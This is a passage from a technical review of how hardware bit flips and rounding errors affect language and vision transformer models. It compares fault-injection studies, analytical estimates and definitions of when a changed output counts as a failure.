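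Integer formats rule out such huge values, but models that use them can still fail catastrophically. *Rotated Robustness (2026)* tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with 8-bit weights and three flips per 10,000 bits. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. The researchers traced representative collapses to single bits. If every collapse had a single-bit cause, the collapse rate would imply only about 180 such bits among the roughly 680 million in the affected weights. A random sample of a few thousand single flips would almost certainly miss them all. It is not known whether a super-weight search would find them.

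*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs (2026)* compares several methods of selecting a single damaging bit to flip. Some methods that used data selected bits whose flips reduced accuracy more than those selected from the weights alone. Flipping the selected bits also cut accuracy by at least half in models that combine the same language model with image input. These results are encouraging for finding the worst bits, but the comparison doesn't test whether a score predicts the effect of flipping an average bit.

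### Analytical estimates and what they predict

Baek's formula comes closest to a purely analytical estimate for a transformer's layers. It adds up the rounding errors that attention, normalisation and the remaining calculations can cause in a layer, then multiplies the sum by $1+\rho$ for each later layer. Baek compared a practical version with the difference between low-precision and 32-bit runs of GPT-2. The correlation was positive in all 18 runs, and including the later layers improved it in 17. The average rank correlation for the order of the layers was only 0.36, which is better than chance but too low for choosing individual layers to protect.

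This test involved only rounding errors, so even a perfect score would not show that the formula predicts fault sensitivity. The bounds derived by Budzinskiy and colleagues also concern rounding. Nobody appears to have compared purely analytical estimates for a language model's components with fault injection on a large scale. The largest check of a predictor that needs no fault injection concerns inputs rather than components.

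### Choosing images for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Ahmadilivani and colleagues examined how the choice of test images affects these models' measured vulnerability to faults. They defined confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the top two classes, and selected the 32 correctly classified ImageNet images with the lowest confidence and the 32 with the highest. They then exposed graphics processors running ViT and Swin to a neutron beam. Faults changed predictions 7.8 times as often for the low-confidence images as for random ones.

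The beam results for the other images are less reliable. Multiplying the reported rates by the average neutron dose gives about 27 changed predictions for each low-confidence set, but only about two to six for each of the other sets. Such small counts may explain why high-confidence images seemed more than twice as vulnerable as random ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

Simulated faults changed 4.5% of ViT's predictions and 2.7% of Swin's across all correctly classified images. For images with a confidence below 0.01, they changed just over 50% of both models' predictions. We would expect about this rate when the top two classes are nearly tied, because a tiny error is as likely to favour the second class as the first.

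Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that random images can severely underestimate vulnerability. This is true of the worst case, since a small random sample can easily contain no near-ties. But a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average, while testing only the images the model is least confident about would make ViT look more than ten times as vulnerable as it is. It is better to sample images from every confidence range and weight the results by how common each range is in use, as *TreeFI* does with stored values.

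### When a changed text is a failure

If any changed prediction is a failure, as in the rule for classifiers, then every changed word in a text would count as a failure, even if the new answer is just as good. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how much this matters. They flipped either the sign bit or the top mantissa bit of values in a part of Qwen3-8B's KV cache that holds a system prompt shared by many requests, then scored the answers by each task's standards. The table shows how flips in the mantissa bit affected 1,000 answers that were correct without the fault.

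| Task | Answers changed | Answers made wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 130 | 2.9 | 2.3% |
| Trivia questions | 5.3 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 640 | 38 | 6.0% |

Programming looks about 25 times as vulnerable as trivia if we measure changed text, but about equally vulnerable if we measure wrong answers. The wrong-answer figure for programming is uncertain because it comes from only four problems. A program can use different variable names and still pass its tests, but a trivia answer is so short that most changes make it wrong.

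Text can also change without any fault. Processing a request alongside different requests slightly changes the rounding, which altered 11% of the programs but made none of them wrong. Chai and colleagues' criterion would count such changes as failures. For generated text, the vulnerability factor is better defined as the probability that a fault turns an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one. The rate at which text changes under faults is still worth reporting, alongside the rate without faults.

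This definition also affects which injection-free score works best. Yamamoto and Matsuura recorded the smallest gap between the top two tokens anywhere in each fault-free answer. They also had the model answer each question 16 times with some randomness and counted the wrong answers. Across 188,340 combinations of flip and question, the gap was generally better at predicting changed text, and the count at predicting harm. All the harm on trivia questions came from the 11% that the model had answered wrong at least once in the 16 tries. The count shows which requests are vulnerable but not which parts of the model are, and it works only if someone can tell right answers from wrong ones.

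Judging whether a change is harmful can be difficult even with a clear standard. Automatic scoring rejected some trivia answers that were only worded differently, such as "Tamar River" instead of "Tamar". After correcting for this, Yamamoto and Matsuura lowered their estimate of the harmful share of changes from 59% to 47%. In another test, the system prompt told the model to refuse medical questions. The harmed answers began with the required refusal but then gave a medical opinion, so a check that looked only for a refusal would have passed them.
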